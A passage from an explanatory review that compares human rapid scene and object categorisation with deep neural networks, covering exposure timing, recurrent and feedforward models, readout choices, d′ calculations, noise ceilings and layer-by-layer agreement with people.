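The recurrent explanation concerns how the brain processes information it already has. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that processing is mainly feedforward for about the first 80 ms after a picture appears. After that, feedback from later visual areas could help to group the parts of an object or fill in missing parts. An unusual pose often hides something important, such as the length of a violin that points towards the viewer. On this account, a mask at 40 ms interrupts the feedback, while a mask at 150 ms leaves time for some of it to help.

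Interactions with brain regions outside the visual system may also contribute. These regions help to direct attention and eye movements, and to combine what a person sees in successive glances. Ollikka and colleagues put these interactions at 150 ms or later, so they can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms, but they could explain some of the further improvement with unlimited time.

All of these explanations predict that people do better with more time, so we can't use the accuracy figures to tell them apart. The brain may even use recurrent circuits to accumulate evidence. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. They argue that visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required feedback might not need it.

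A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper feedforward network that uses the same weights several times. A very deep feedforward network might therefore do in one pass what a shallow recurrent network does in several steps. A useful test has to compare networks of similar size on more than accuracy.

### Brain signals and response times for natural and man-made scenes

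Karapetian, Boyanova and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization*, compared deep convolutional networks with people on scene categorisation. Thirty people looked at 60 photographs, half natural (beaches, canyons and forests) and half man-made (apartment buildings, bedrooms and highways). Each photograph stayed on the screen for 500 ms without a mask, and people had 700 ms from when it appeared to respond. In half of the blocks they pressed a key to report whether the scene was natural or man-made. In the others they ignored the scene and reported the colour of a small cross on top of it.

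People were right on 79.2% of the scene trials and took 492 ms on average to respond. Because the picture was still there when they typically responded, the experiment provides little evidence about brief viewing. Its purpose was to find out which brain signals predict how fast people respond, and whether a network takes longer on the same pictures.

The researchers recorded electrical activity with 64 electrodes on the scalp. For each moment after the picture appeared, they trained a simple classifier to tell natural from man-made scenes by the pattern of voltages. As with Sofer and colleagues' classifier, scenes far from the boundary between the categories should be easy, so people should categorise them quickly.

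The classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart from about 65 ms and did best at about 160 ms. People responded faster to scenes farther from the boundary, but for all scenes together this correlation was reliable only from 140 to 180 ms. It was strongest at 160 ms, at −0.22.

The relation also held when the brain signals came from the coloured-cross blocks and the response times came from the scene task (−0.17). People's brains therefore seem to have processed the type of scene even when the task did not require it. The distances did not predict how fast people named the colour of the cross, as one would expect if the distances reflect the scene.

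Karapetian and colleagues then tested two convolutional networks. One had seven layers with recurrent connections inside each layer and processed each picture over eight time steps. The other had 14 layers, no recurrent connections and the same number of weights. Both had already learned to classify objects, and the researchers trained them further on 2,400 pictures of natural and man-made scenes.

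After each step, the recurrent network outputs a probability for "natural" and one for "man-made", and the closer the two are, the more uncertain the output is. The researchers defined the network's response time as the first step at which this uncertainty fell below a set threshold. The feedforward network has no time steps, so they put a readout after every second layer and counted layers instead of steps. They chose each threshold to fit the response times of 29 people and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each person had been left out once.

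The recurrent network's response times had a correlation of 0.25 with people's over all scenes, 0.24 for natural scenes and 0.31 for man-made ones. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, although no model could predict a single person's response times fully because they are noisy. The feedforward network's response times also correlated with people's, and the recurrent network was reliably better only for man-made scenes.

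The recurrent network also matched the brain recordings better at many moments. The researchers measured how different each pair of scenes was in the recordings and in the networks' layers, then compared the two sets of differences. The recurrent network's response times showed the same relation to the brain signals between about 100 and 200 ms as people's did.

These results favour recurrence, but the recurrent network was also better at the task, getting 98% of the 60 scenes right against 82% for the feedforward one. The feedforward network was right on every natural scene but on only 63% of the man-made ones, so it was heavily biased towards answering "natural". Recurrence reliably improved the prediction of response times only for man-made scenes, so some of its advantage may come from the feedforward network having learned the task less well. Karapetian and colleagues suspect that they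 found no advantage for natural scenes because the signal in their data was weaker for those scenes.

### Networks that choose how long to run

Karapetian and colleagues chose the number of layers and time steps themselves. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) used training to set how many of each a network used. They started with a recurrent network of six layers and five time steps, and added penalties for using many filters (breadth), many layers (depth) or late time steps (time). Breadth, depth and time could partly replace one another, so networks with quite different shapes reached the same accuracy.

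In one version, the network could weight its later time steps more for some pictures than for others. When the researchers covered 20% of each picture with a grey square, which the network had not been trained on, its average time rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps and its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%. The increase in time was small, but in the direction the recurrent account predicts.

The researchers also compared the network's time on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with people's median response times for the same pictures. The correlation was 0.299, although the network was trained without human data. Hard pictures slow everyone down, so they controlled for how much people disagreed about each picture, and the correlation fell only to 0.258. It was still 0.213 for the 3,565 pictures on which everyone agreed.

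Butkus and colleagues caution that people typically took 1 to 2 seconds to respond, much longer than a few extra cycles in the cortex would take. People had to find one of ten labels arranged around the picture and click on it, which may have added about a second. Among the pictures with a median response time under 1.5 seconds, the correlation was 0.150. Only 110 pictures had a median under 1.2 seconds, too few for a reliable estimate, so the study can't show whether the result holds at the speed of a rapid categorisation task.

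The network always runs all five steps, and its "time" measures how much its final answer relies on the later ones.

### No exposure time equals one pass

Nobody has found an exposure time at which a person does the equivalent of one pass through a network. One difficulty is that an exposure that equalises accuracy on one set of pictures can leave a gap on another. Ollikka and colleagues found that at 40 ms people matched the networks on objects in unusual poses but were about nine points worse than the networks on upright objects, which people recognised almost perfectly at 150 ms.

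People also differ in how long they need to see a picture. In *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, 20 students sorted filtered photographs as beaches, forests, cities or highways. A program adjusted the SOA for each student, aiming for 70% correct. The final SOAs ranged from 16.7 to 83.3 ms, so an exposure that is hard for one student may be easy for another. Setting the SOA separately for each person makes the task equally difficult for everyone, but it doesn't show how many processing steps anyone completed.

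Screens add a smaller uncertainty. They can change the picture only once per frame, so timing is adjustable in steps of 16.7 ms on a 60 Hz screen, or 6.25 ms on the screen Bacon-Macé and colleagues used. When Kang and colleagues checked their 80 ms exposures, the median was 83.9 ms online and 87.4 ms in the laboratory, where most exposures lasted between 69 and 121 ms. Errors of that size matter little at 80 ms, but at an SOA of 20 ms they could determine whether people see anything.

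Researchers can test several exposure times, as Klein and colleagues did, and report how accuracy and errors change between them. Those who use only one can at least describe it, along with the mask and the response deadline. Few researchers outside vision science do this. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers introducing tests that ask questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

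## Getting a yes or no from a network and comparing accuracy

A person answers "animal or no animal?" by pressing one of two keys. The last layer of a network trained on ImageNet instead gives a number for each of a thousand categories, such as tabby cat or studio couch. Researchers have to turn those numbers, or the numbers in an earlier layer, into a yes or a no. They can do this in several ways, and their choice can change the network's score by several percentage points.

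### Turning a thousand categories into two answers

The simplest way to get a yes or no is to pool the original categories. The network converts its thousand numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher adds the probabilities of all the animal categories and counts a total above 0.5 as a yes. Jérémie and Perrinet (2022), in *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, did this with VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. They identified the animal categories using WordNet, a database of English words that records, for instance, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal.

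Pooling needs no further training, but the category probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher probability for one object leaves less for the others. Suppose a network processes a photograph of a cat on a sofa and gives 0.35 to tabby cat, 0.20 to Egyptian cat and 0.40 to studio couch. The cat categories add up to 0.55, so the answer is "animal", even though studio couch has the highest single probability. With a larger sofa, the cat categories might add up to only 0.45, and the answer would be "no animal", although the cat is just as visible. Pooling is therefore closer to a test of what the picture mainly shows than to the task people do, which is to say whether there is an animal anywhere in it.

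Researchers can also replace the last layer with a new one that has a single output, the probability that the picture contains an animal. They train the new layer on labelled pictures with and without animals, and either freeze the earlier weights or let them change too, which is usually called fine-tuning.

A linear classifier like the one Sofer and colleagues applied to their gist measurements can be trained on any layer of a network. Eberhardt and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer, so they could follow accuracy from the bottom of a network to the top. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a more powerful one could do some of the recognition itself, and its score would then reveal less about the layer.

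Eberhardt and colleagues' method may have favoured the later layers. The first layer of VGG16 produces more than three million values per picture, but they gave the classifier a random sample of only 4,096 from each convolutional layer. The final layers have 4,096 values or fewer, so the classifier received all of them. This difference may explain some of the rise in accuracy with depth.

Jérémie and Perrinet compared several readouts of VGG16 on pictures from ImageNet and on the 1,200 photographs that Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) had shown to people for *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*.

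| Readout of VGG16 | ImageNet pictures | The 2007 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled original categories | 99% | 95% |
| New last layer | 97% | 94% |
| All layers retrained | 96% | 92% |
| New last layer, training pictures also flipped, rotated or greyed | 97% | 91% |
| New last layer, training pictures distorted automatically | 95% | 88% |
| People, brief masked view | – | 80% |

The same network scored from 88% to 95% on the same photographs, depending on the readout. Every readout was more accurate than the people, by 8 to 15 percentage points. The first column probably overstates the pooled readout's accuracy, because the pictures came from the collection VGG16 was trained on.

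No readout is best in all conditions. Retraining all the layers lowered the score for Jérémie and Perrinet, perhaps because they used only 2,000 training pictures. When Eberhardt and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network, its accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.0%. Pooling did best on upright photographs, but its accuracy fell from 99% to 85% when Jérémie and Perrinet rotated the ImageNet pictures at random. Only the two readouts trained on altered pictures stayed accurate at every angle.

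Two of their controls concern what the readout learns. In one, they divided the ImageNet categories into two groups at random and trained the network to tell the groups apart. It did about as badly as a network trained on the animal question from scratch, which reached only 64%. A new layer can separate animals from everything else presumably because the earlier layers already represent different animals similarly. In the other control, they removed man-made objects from the pictures without animals. Accuracy dropped but stayed above 80%, so part of the original score came from answering "no animal" when the network recognised man-made objects.

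### Sensitivity and the d′ formula

A leaning towards one answer distorts percent correct but not d′. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for an animal, and that this amount varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Pictures with animals give more evidence on average, so their curve sits further along the scale. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

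d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2.

The feedforward network that Karapetian and colleagues tested leaned heavily towards answering "natural". It was right on all 30 natural scenes and on 19 of the 30 man-made ones, or 82% overall. An unbiased observer with 82% correct has a d′ of about 1.8. If "natural" counts as the yes answer, the network's false-alarm rate was 11 in 30, and z(0.37) is −0.34. Its hit rate was 100%, for which z is infinite, so a common correction subtracts half a trial, giving 29.5 out of 30. The d′ is then 2.13 + 0.34 = 2.47. By this measure the network separated the scenes better than its accuracy suggests, but its cut-off was badly placed. With so few scenes,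 the exact figure depends on the correction.

Many papers report only the percentage correct. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of picture and the observer has no leaning, the cut-off lies halfway between the curves, at a distance of d′/2 from each centre. The proportion correct is then the area under a bell curve up to d′/2, so:

d′ = 2 × z(proportion correct)

In forced-choice tasks, people see two pictures and pick the one with the animal. They can compare two samples of evidence, so the same sensitivity produces a higher score than in a yes/no task. The formula is therefore different, with d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

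Eberhardt and colleagues report that people were right on 77.4% of trials in their yes-or-no task, with an average d′ of 1.06. By our calculation, z(0.774) is 0.752, so with no leaning towards either answer d′ should be 2 × 0.752, or about 1.50. The forced-choice formula gives √2 × 0.752 = 1.06, which matches the published value. Eberhardt and colleagues don't state which formula they used, so we can't be sure this is the reason. At a given accuracy, a leaning towards one answer would raise d′ rather than lower it, and so would averaging over people of different ability, as long as they score above chance.

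The people Sofer and colleagues tested had a d′ of 1.44 when they looked for forests among other natural scenes. Comparing this with the 1.06 for animals could wrongly suggest that forests are much easier to detect. With 1.50 instead, the two tasks look about equally hard, assuming that Sofer and colleagues used the yes-or-no formula. Readers can check a published d′ for a balanced yes-or-no task by computing 2 × z from the accuracy. If the published value is well below that, it was probably calculated with another formula.

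The same difference in accuracy also corresponds to a larger difference in d′ when accuracy is high. For an unbiased observer, an increase from 95% to 97% correct raises d′ from 3.29 to 3.76, or nearly half a unit, whereas an increase from 80% to 82% raises it by about 0.15.

### The comparison of 2007

Serre, Oliva and Poggio's model, which learned differently from today's networks, scored almost the same as people. It has alternating layers of "simple" and "complex" units, modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's cells. In the first layer, simple units respond to edges and bars at four orientations and several sizes. Each complex unit in the next layer takes the strongest response among simple units that share an orientation but differ slightly in position and size. Later layers repeat this pattern, with simple units that respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and contours.

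A simple unit in these later layers compares its input from the previous layer, x, with a stored pattern, w. Its response is exp(−Σ(wⱼ − xⱼ)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls along a bell curve of width σ as the patterns diverge. A filter in a standard convolutional network computes a weighted sum instead, but both models take the strongest response in a neighbourhood.

The model had about 10 million units. Serre and colleagues set the properties of the early layers from recordings of the visual cortex, and the middle layers stored patterns from unlabelled natural images. Only the top of the model learned to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. For each run, the researchers picked half of the 1,200 photographs at random, stored a quarter of that half as templates, and trained a linear classifier on the labels. They tested it on the other half and repeated the procedure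 20 times, without adjusting anything to fit the human answers.

Six hundred of the photographs showed animals and 600 did not. Serre and colleagues sorted the animals into four groups of 150 by distance: heads, bodies that filled the picture, bodies within a scene, and small animals or groups far away. They matched each group with pictures taken from a similar distance, half of natural scenes and half of man-made ones. The pictures matched with the heads showed things less than a metre from the camera, and those matched with the far animals showed views of more than 100 metres.

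Twenty-four people saw each grey photograph for 20 ms, then a blank screen for 30 ms, then a noise mask for 80 ms, so the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) was 50 ms. They pressed a key for yes or no as quickly and accurately as they could. They were right on 80% of trials and the model on 82%, and the difference was not significant at any of the four distances.

The model and the people also tended to give the same answers to the same pictures. For each picture, Serre and colleagues compared the percentage of people who answered "animal" with the percentage of the model's runs that did.

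| Distance of the animal | Correlation between people and model |
|---|---|
| Head | 0.71 |
| Body filling the picture | 0.84 |
| Body within a scene | 0.71 |
| Far away | 0.60 |

These correlations are high, but each group seems to have included pictures without animals. If so, part of the agreement comes from the model and people both getting most pictures right. They disagreed sharply on some pictures. For example, every run of the model classified one picture as an animal, but only 29% of people did. Serre and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the model's small training set of 600 pictures.

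In another experiment, 21 people saw the pictures with SOAs of 20, 50 or 80 ms, or with no mask. The model's hit rate matched people's between 50 and 80 ms. With more time than that, people did better than the model, and Serre and colleagues left open whether feedback explained this. They estimated that signals from later areas start to have a significant effect when the gap between picture and mask is about 40 to 60 ms, so a feedforward model should match people best at about the SOA they had chosen. *Learning a Dictionary of Shape-Components in Visual Cortex*, Serre's doctoral thesis (2006), had already reported a close match at about 50 ms.

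The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. People's accuracy climbs from near chance to its ceiling as the SOA grows, so a model whose accuracy falls between those two will match people at some SOA. The match is interesting because it came at roughly the SOA predicted from the timing of the visual system, but that prediction has a wide margin of error. The pictures might also have helped the model. The animals came from the Corel library, in which Zhu and colleagues found sharp animals against blurred backgrounds, and the other pictures came from a different collection. Matching the two sets for distance would not necessarily have removed that clue, and a classifier trained on half of the pictures could have learned it.

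### When networks outscored people

Within ten years, the scores of networks and people were no longer close. Eberhardt and colleagues reported 95% to 97% accuracy for the top layer of VGG16, against 77.4% for people. On the 2007 photographs, pooling the same network's categories gave 95% accuracy, although nobody had trained it on those photographs or on the yes-or-no question.

Klein and colleagues point out that when all models did much worse than people, it was reasonable to regard the most accurate model as the most human-like. Once models do as well as people or better, higher accuracy no longer makes a model a better match. Their ten networks were right on 98.2% to 100% of clean photographs, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers added noise or blur until the most modern networks fell below 90%.

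People have not lost every such comparison. Xu, Kankanhalli and Zhao (2019), in *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations*, tested 33 people on 480 grey photographs. In each block, participants looked for one category (people, animals, food, vehicles or sport). Each picture appeared for 20 ms, and a mask followed 0 to 110 ms after it disappeared. Participants had one second to respond, and their accuracy ranged from 90.0% for animals to 92.8% for vehicles.

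The network in this study was a detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them. The answer is yes if it finds the target. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 35,000 other pictures from the same collection. It did as well as people or better on four of the targets. Its lead was clearest on the smallest targets. People's accuracy fell from 94.6% on the largest targets to 86.0% on the smallest, while the detector's hardly changed.

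People did better than the detector on sport. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training labels were the cause. The labels marked only the equipment, which is often tiny in the picture, whereas people could also use posture and clothing. The detector's lower score may therefore come from how the researchers translated "sport" into objects.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) is the most direct recent test of brief viewing. It used 600 photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Twenty-five people saw each photograph for 50 ms and for 200 ms, always followed by a mask, and chose among ten names with no time limit. They were right 86% of the time at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms.

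Most of the models got a new last layer, trained on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. One model, CoCa, got no new layer because it can match pictures with text. It turns the picture and each written label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose numbers best match the picture's.

People were more accurate than every purely convolutional network at both exposures. The newer models, CoCa and two transformers, scored slightly above people at 50 ms, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak for CoCa and absent or inconclusive for the transformers. At 200 ms CoCa matched people. Kul and Wills had chosen the ten categories by how difficult they were for convolutional networks, without regard to human performance. On the three easiest categories, every model scored above people at 50 ms.

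These results differ from those of Eberhardt and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. Kul and Wills tested their networks on a new kind of photograph, while Eberhardt and colleagues trained and tested on ImageNet. Choosing among ten names is also a different task from answering yes or no. Kang and colleagues found that, for questions about pictures, going from two options to the original set of up to five lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points and models' by 18 to 26.

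Models may have little room left to improve at naming the kind of place. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that two vision-language models named the scene correctly in 96.2% and 97.0% of full photographs. At that level, accuracy gives researchers very little to compare. The same models were less reliable at naming objects. One was correct in only 62% of full scenes, and in 71% when the background was hidden.

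### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against reading too much into differences in scores. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, look longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, so they have some idea of what should happen. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, probably because they can't yet control their hands well.

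Firestone is mainly concerned with machines that fail where people succeed. He recommends three ways to make comparisons between them fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, for instance by passing pictures through a model of the eye. They can give people the limits of machines, such as a fixed list of labels. Where neither makes sense, they can give people and machines different versions of the task, each suited to the one doing it.

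Eberhardt and colleagues ran a control experiment with 77 people and three response deadlines. People were right 74% of the time with 500 ms to respond and 84% with 1,000 ms. Extending the deadline to 2,000 ms made no further difference. By the yes-or-no formula, d′ rose from about 1.3 at 500 ms to 2.0 at 1,000 ms, although the pictures and the 50 ms exposure were the same. So a good part of the network's lead over people who had 500 ms to respond came from the deadline.

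The ten points may reflect more than slow motor responses. Eberhardt and colleagues used no mask, so people who had longer to respond could also keep processing the picture. They still scored well below the network. In the study by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time recognised 98% of upright objects, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain many of the errors people make in a hurry.

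People also get less information from the screen than the network gets from the file. Eberhardt and colleagues estimate that their pictures covered 5 to 11 degrees of people's field of view, depending on the screen and how people sat. Human vision is sharpest over only about 2 degrees, and 50 ms is too short to move the eyes. The network received every part of the picture in equal detail. A snake at the edge of the frame is therefore harder for a person to detect than for a network, even if both would recognise it equally well in full detail.

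Kang and colleagues found an extreme case in a published test that involves finding small details in large pictures. The reported human score is 98.95%, but their own participants scored 60.6% on a sample of the questions, even though they chose between two options, saw the question in advance and had unlimited time. The researchers think the targets may have been too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. Most of the models that read picture and question together correctly answered one such question that at most two in five people got right.

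### Five checks applied to a network's lead

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for studies like these. They ask researchers to isolate the property they want to study, match conditions for people and machines, distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, test whether the result holds in other settings, and resist interpreting machines in human terms.

Most comparisons do poorly at isolating the cause of a difference in accuracy. VGG16 differs from a person in its training on over a million labelled pictures, its number of layers, its evenly sharp input and its lack of feedback. Any of these could explain its higher accuracy, and researchers need further tests to tell which. Funke and colleagues conclude that researchers must always consider human accuracy together with the timing of the experiment, because exposure time has no direct equivalent in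 a network.

A feedforward network that scores 95% shows that a single pass can be enough to detect animals in those photographs, but not that people use a single pass or the same features. The network's lead over people may also not hold for other pictures, since pooled VGG16's accuracy dropped 14 points on rotated photographs.

An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows how a network's high accuracy can be mistaken for a human-like understanding of the task. They trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones among scattered line segments. It was right on 99.95% of test pictures, against 88.4% for people, and it also coped with some new kinds of outline. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, which suggests it had not learned what a closed outline is. A second network that could use only patches of the picture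 33 pixels across still got close to 90%. It could do much of the task by finding loose ends of short lines.

The network's lead in that experiment was larger than the difference in raw scores. People saw two pictures in succession and chose the one with the closed outline, which is a forced-choice task. By the formulas above, their score of 88.4% corresponds to about 80% in a yes-or-no task.

In another experiment, a difference between people and machines disappeared when the conditions were matched. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could barely recognise the objects. Cropping slightly further lowered people's accuracy by 0.71 on average but machines' by only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that people use features that machines lack. Funke and colleagues instead let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, and its accuracy fell by 0.99 when these were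 cropped slightly further. Firestone cites this as a case where a fair test needed different pictures for people and machines.

Firestone and Funke and colleagues disagree about a third case, judging whether two shapes are the same. Firestone treats it as a difference between people and networks that remains after fair testing. Nine convolutional networks had performed at or near chance, and the best of them could not solve one problem after a million examples, though people learn it from six. Funke and colleagues trained a deeper network on 28,000 pictures per problem, and it reached high accuracy. Firestone regards such training as inefficient. Funke and colleagues answer that people have a lifetime of practice in seeing, so comparing only the examples seen in the experiment is unfair to the network. Animal detection raises the same difficulty, since nobody knows how many animals a participant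 has seen.

### Whether the speed limit is unfair

A defender of rapid categorisation can reply that the limits are deliberate. Serre and colleagues chose a masked task because their model has no eye movements or feedback and was not meant to explain how people see when they have time to look. Firestone himself lists brief exposure among the machine-like limits that researchers can reasonably put on people. Funke and colleagues also accept that researchers may define the behaviour they want to study as what happens within a certain time.

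The reply is sound for research on the first pass of vision, but it changes the meaning of a network's lead. If a model is meant to describe what people extract in one quick pass, scoring 95% against their 80% is a failure to match them, because the model extracts much more. Calling the same result "superhuman" requires a comparison with people who have time to look properly. Similarly, Kang and colleagues recommend judging a model's capability against people who see the question first and can look for as long as they like. They reserve the 80 ms glimpse for diagnosing what kinds of errors a model makes.

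The defence works less well for the response deadline, which also limits the time for deciding and pressing the key. Kul and Wills used a mask and let people answer at their own pace. With that design, slow decisions and key presses reduce accuracy much less, so people's errors are better evidence of what they saw.

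## Comparing which pictures are hard

A network that gets 95% of pictures right and people who get 77% right may still find the same pictures hard. To check, researchers give every picture one decision score from people and one from the network, then calculate an image-level correlation, which measures how similarly the two sets of scores rank the pictures. Eberhardt and colleagues used this method in 2016 and concluded that people may detect animals with features of intermediate complexity, simpler than those in a modern network's top layers.

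### Scoring each picture

The human score is the share of participants who categorised the picture correctly. For the network, Eberhardt and colleagues used the picture's distance from a linear classifier's boundary between animals and everything else. The distance is positive if the picture lies on the correct side and negative if it lies on the wrong one. A large positive score means that the network was right by a wide margin.

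Made-up scores for five photographs show how the comparison works.

| Photograph | People correct | Network's distance | Human rank | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | 95% | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat facing the camera | 85% | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bridge | 75% | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Snake on gravel | 60% | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Moth on bark | 30% | −0.3 | 5 | 5 |

Percentages and distances have different units, so the researchers compare only the ranks. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each of n pictures:

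ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The scores must measure only difficulty. Correlating the share of people who answered "animal" with the network's distance towards the animal side does not isolate it. Any two observers who are usually right will put most animals at one end and most other pictures at the other, so the correlation will be high whatever they find difficult. Eberhardt and colleagues report that their best layer reached 0.829 when the correlation included the correct answer, but only 0.383 when it did not. The correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 for the 2007 model of Serre, Oliva and Poggio compare shares of "animal" answers, so 0.829 is the comparable figure.

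### The noise ceiling

A picture's human score depends partly on who happened to see it. In the main experiment, 204 people saw 1,800 pictures divided into six sets, or about 34 people per picture if each set had the same number of viewers. The standard error of a proportion p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 percentage points for a picture of average difficulty (p = 0.774). If 80% of all people would recognise one picture and 75% another, scores from groups of 34 will be in the wrong order about three times in ten.

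Eberhardt and colleagues also dropped the 13.7% of trials on which people missed the 500 ms deadline. That leaves about 29 answers per picture and an error of nearly 8 points. Correct answers took 429 ms on average, only 71 ms less than the deadline. Late answers probably came more often from hard pictures. If so, the dropped trials were the most informative about difficulty.

No model can predict this noise, so researchers measure how well one group of people predicts another and treat the result, the noise ceiling, as roughly the best a model could do. Eberhardt and colleagues estimated it at 0.74 by repeatedly drawing random samples of 180 participants from their pool, with repeats allowed, and correlating pairs of samples. Any two samples included many of the same people, whose mistakes and lucky guesses appeared in both and raised the correlation. A rough calculation suggests that two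 separate groups of this size would correlate at slightly under 0.7.

A network gives the same score every time, so it adds no noise of its own and could in principle exceed the agreement between two noisy groups. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, correct for noise on both sides:

corrected ρ = ρ(model, people) / √(ρ(model, model) × ρ(people, people))

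The two terms under the root are reliabilities, which the researchers get by splitting each observer's trials into halves and correlating the halves. A model that behaved exactly like the average person would have an expected score of 1, however noisy the data.

A fixed network has a reliability of 1, so the corrected correlation for the best layer in Eberhardt and colleagues' study is 0.383 / √0.74, or about 0.45. Using 0.69 for the human reliability instead of 0.74 gives 0.46, so the choice makes little difference. Squaring 0.45 gives 0.20, so the layer accounts for about a fifth of the repeatable differences in difficulty between pictures.

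Human difficulty scores become very stable with more answers per picture. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports a correlation of 0.90 between people's scores for the same pictures in two separate experimental settings.

### Agreement layer by layer

Eberhardt and colleagues compared people with every layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, which have 8, 16 and 19 layers. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth, and the top layers were more accurate than people.

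In all three networks, agreement with people about which pictures were hard rose until about 70% of the network's depth and then fell. In the retrained VGG16, it peaked at 0.383 ± 0.026 in layer conv5_2.

The top layer of VGG16 typically did better than people on snakes, camouflaged animals and objects in unusual settings. Limits on human eyesight in a 50 ms glance could explain some of this advantage, but not why the network did worse on standard views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera.

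The peak may occur because a short deadline stops visual processing partway, at a stage like the network's middle layers. If so, people given more time should agree more with the top layers. Eberhardt and colleagues tested this with the 77 people in their deadline experiment (the paper gives the longest deadline as 2,000 ms in some places and 1,500 ms in another). Agreement rose slightly with longer deadlines, but about as much for the middle layers as for the top ones.

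That result counts against the idea that processing is interrupted partway through the layers. It fits better with the researchers' other suggestion, that people use extra time for recurrent processing. But the control was small. Each participant saw a third of the pictures at each deadline, so each score comes from about 26 people.

Eberhardt and colleagues chose a deadline over a mask because a mask can impair some kinds of picture more than others. One reviewer of their paper thought a mask would have strengthened the argument. Without one, people's answers may reflect more than a single pass, so they are harder to compare with the depth of a feedforward network.

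### Does the peak reveal intermediate features?

Conv5_2 is late for a layer described as "intermediate". It is the twelfth of VGG16's 16 layers, followed by only one more convolutional layer and three fully connected layers. In an early version of their paper, Eberhardt and colleagues placed the peak after about 10 layers and called this consistent with the number of processing stages in the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. In the conference version, they mention the estimate of about 10 stages but no longer present the peak as a match.

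The results from the three networks do not support such a match. A depth of 70% is about the sixth layer in AlexNet and about the thirteenth in VGG19. If the peak showed how many stages people use, it should have come after the same number of layers in each network, but it came at the same fraction of each network's depth. One reviewer pointed out that a researcher could get any number of stages by choosing the network's depth. Another wondered whether the peak in a network of about 150 layers would fall at roughly 10% of its depth. Eberhardt and colleagues tested no network that deep, and they did not check whether the features at 70% of AlexNet's depth resemble those at 70% of VGG19's.

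The fall after the peak has at least two possible causes. The features in the top layers may be more complex than the ones people use, as Eberhardt and colleagues propose, or the top layers may be too good at the task. VGG16 was wrong on about 90 of the 1,800 pictures at 95% correct, and on about 54 at 97%, after retraining. The distances still rank the other pictures, but once nearly every animal is well on the correct side of the boundary, that ranking may have little to do with how hard the animals are to see. Pictures hard enough that the top layers make as many errors on them as people do would help separate the two explanations.

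Another reviewer noticed that the network reaches human accuracy at a much lower layer (about 30% of the way up, by a fellow reviewer's reading) than the layer whose difficulty ranking of the pictures best matches people's. That higher layer is therefore already more accurate than people, and the paper does not explain why.

Jérémie and Perrinet tested depth differently, by removing up to 12 of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and retraining the rest to detect animals. Accuracy stayed close to the 2007 model's, dropping slightly once nine or more layers were removed. This supports part of the 2016 conclusion by showing that fairly simple features are enough to detect most animals in upright photographs.

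The shortened networks were much worse at rotated pictures, though. With eight layers removed, average accuracy across all rotations was 73%, compared with 91% for the full network. People recognise animals well at any angle, so a network with few layers would be a poor model of human recognition on such pictures.

Jérémie and Perrinet also cut the pictures into square patches and shuffled them. Accuracy stayed high with patches of 64 pixels or more and fell sharply at 32, which suggests that the networks rely on fragments of about that size. For the full network they report a correspondence of about 0.84 with people's correct answers on the 2007 photographs, but they don't define the figure. If it is the share of pictures on which network and people were both right or both wrong, two observers with the same accuracies (88% and 80%) but unrelated errors would reach about 0.73. Jérémie and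 Perrinet did not compare difficulty layer by layer, so their work does not settle what causes the peak.

### Agreement depends on the level of averaging

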